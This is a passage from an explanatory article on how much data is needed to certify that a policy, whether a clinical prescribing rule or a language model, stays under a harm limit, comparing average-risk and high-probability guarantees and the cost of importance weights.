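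The table compares how much data is needed to test one fixed policy against a 5% limit on harm, when each patient is either harmed or not and the test needs no importance weights. The average-risk test adds one imaginary harmed patient to the data, as in conformal policy control.

| | Average risk | High probability, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest test patients, if none is harmed | 19 | 59 |
| Most harmed patients allowed among 1,000 | 49 | 38 |

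Prinster and colleagues also compared the two guarantees on medical answers from a language model. The methods removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims. At the same limit, their average-risk method kept at least as many true claims as a high-probability method, and often many more.

### Why direct evaluation needs less data

These methods differ in what they measure as well as in how much data they use.

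| Method | What the guarantee limits | Data for the guarantee | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian insulin policy | Increase in low blood sugar | Part of 30 to 150 daily trajectories | Approximate |
| HC-RLHF | Average score from the cost model | 4,000 new responses | Approximate |
| Certified Safety Curation | Unsafe share of the selected data | 200 labelled trajectories | Finite-sample |
| Conformal policy control | Average harm across datasets | Depends on the largest weight | Finite-sample with exact weights |

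Importance weights increase the number of records these tests need. If a record can have a weight of 10 and the average weight is 1, the imaginary record in conformal policy control counts as ten records. With a 5% limit, the smallest possible sample then rises from 19 records to 190. A 95% bound from the empirical Bernstein inequality would need about 1,700 records, even if none of them showed harm.

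One variant of the method in *Certified Safety Curation* imitates high-return trajectories more often, using weights between about 0.14 and 7.4. The paper estimates that certifying the weighted share of unsafe trajectories would take about 6,700 labels instead of 200.

The difference is clearest in language models, which build responses from tokens (words or parts of words). The importance weight of a 200-token response is a product of 200 ratios, one per token. If the mean squared ratio were 1.04 per token, as for the earlier candidate that chose one of two actions 60% of the time, the mean squared weight would be about 2,500. Testing the new model on the old model's responses could then take about 10 million responses to match the precision of 4,000 from the new model. Generating new responses avoids the weights, and nobody has to act on those responses.

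The clinic can also evaluate some harms directly. A pharmacist can check, without treating anyone, whether the new rule would prescribe a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. If the pharmacist found no such prescription in a random sample of 59 first visits, the clinic could be 95% confident that the rule makes this mistake at fewer than 5% of first visits. Later visits are harder to check because the patient's condition depends on earlier prescriptions. And a pharmacist can't tell from a prescription alone whether the patient will recover, so certifying a limit on treatment failures still requires importance weights, a reliable model or real patients.
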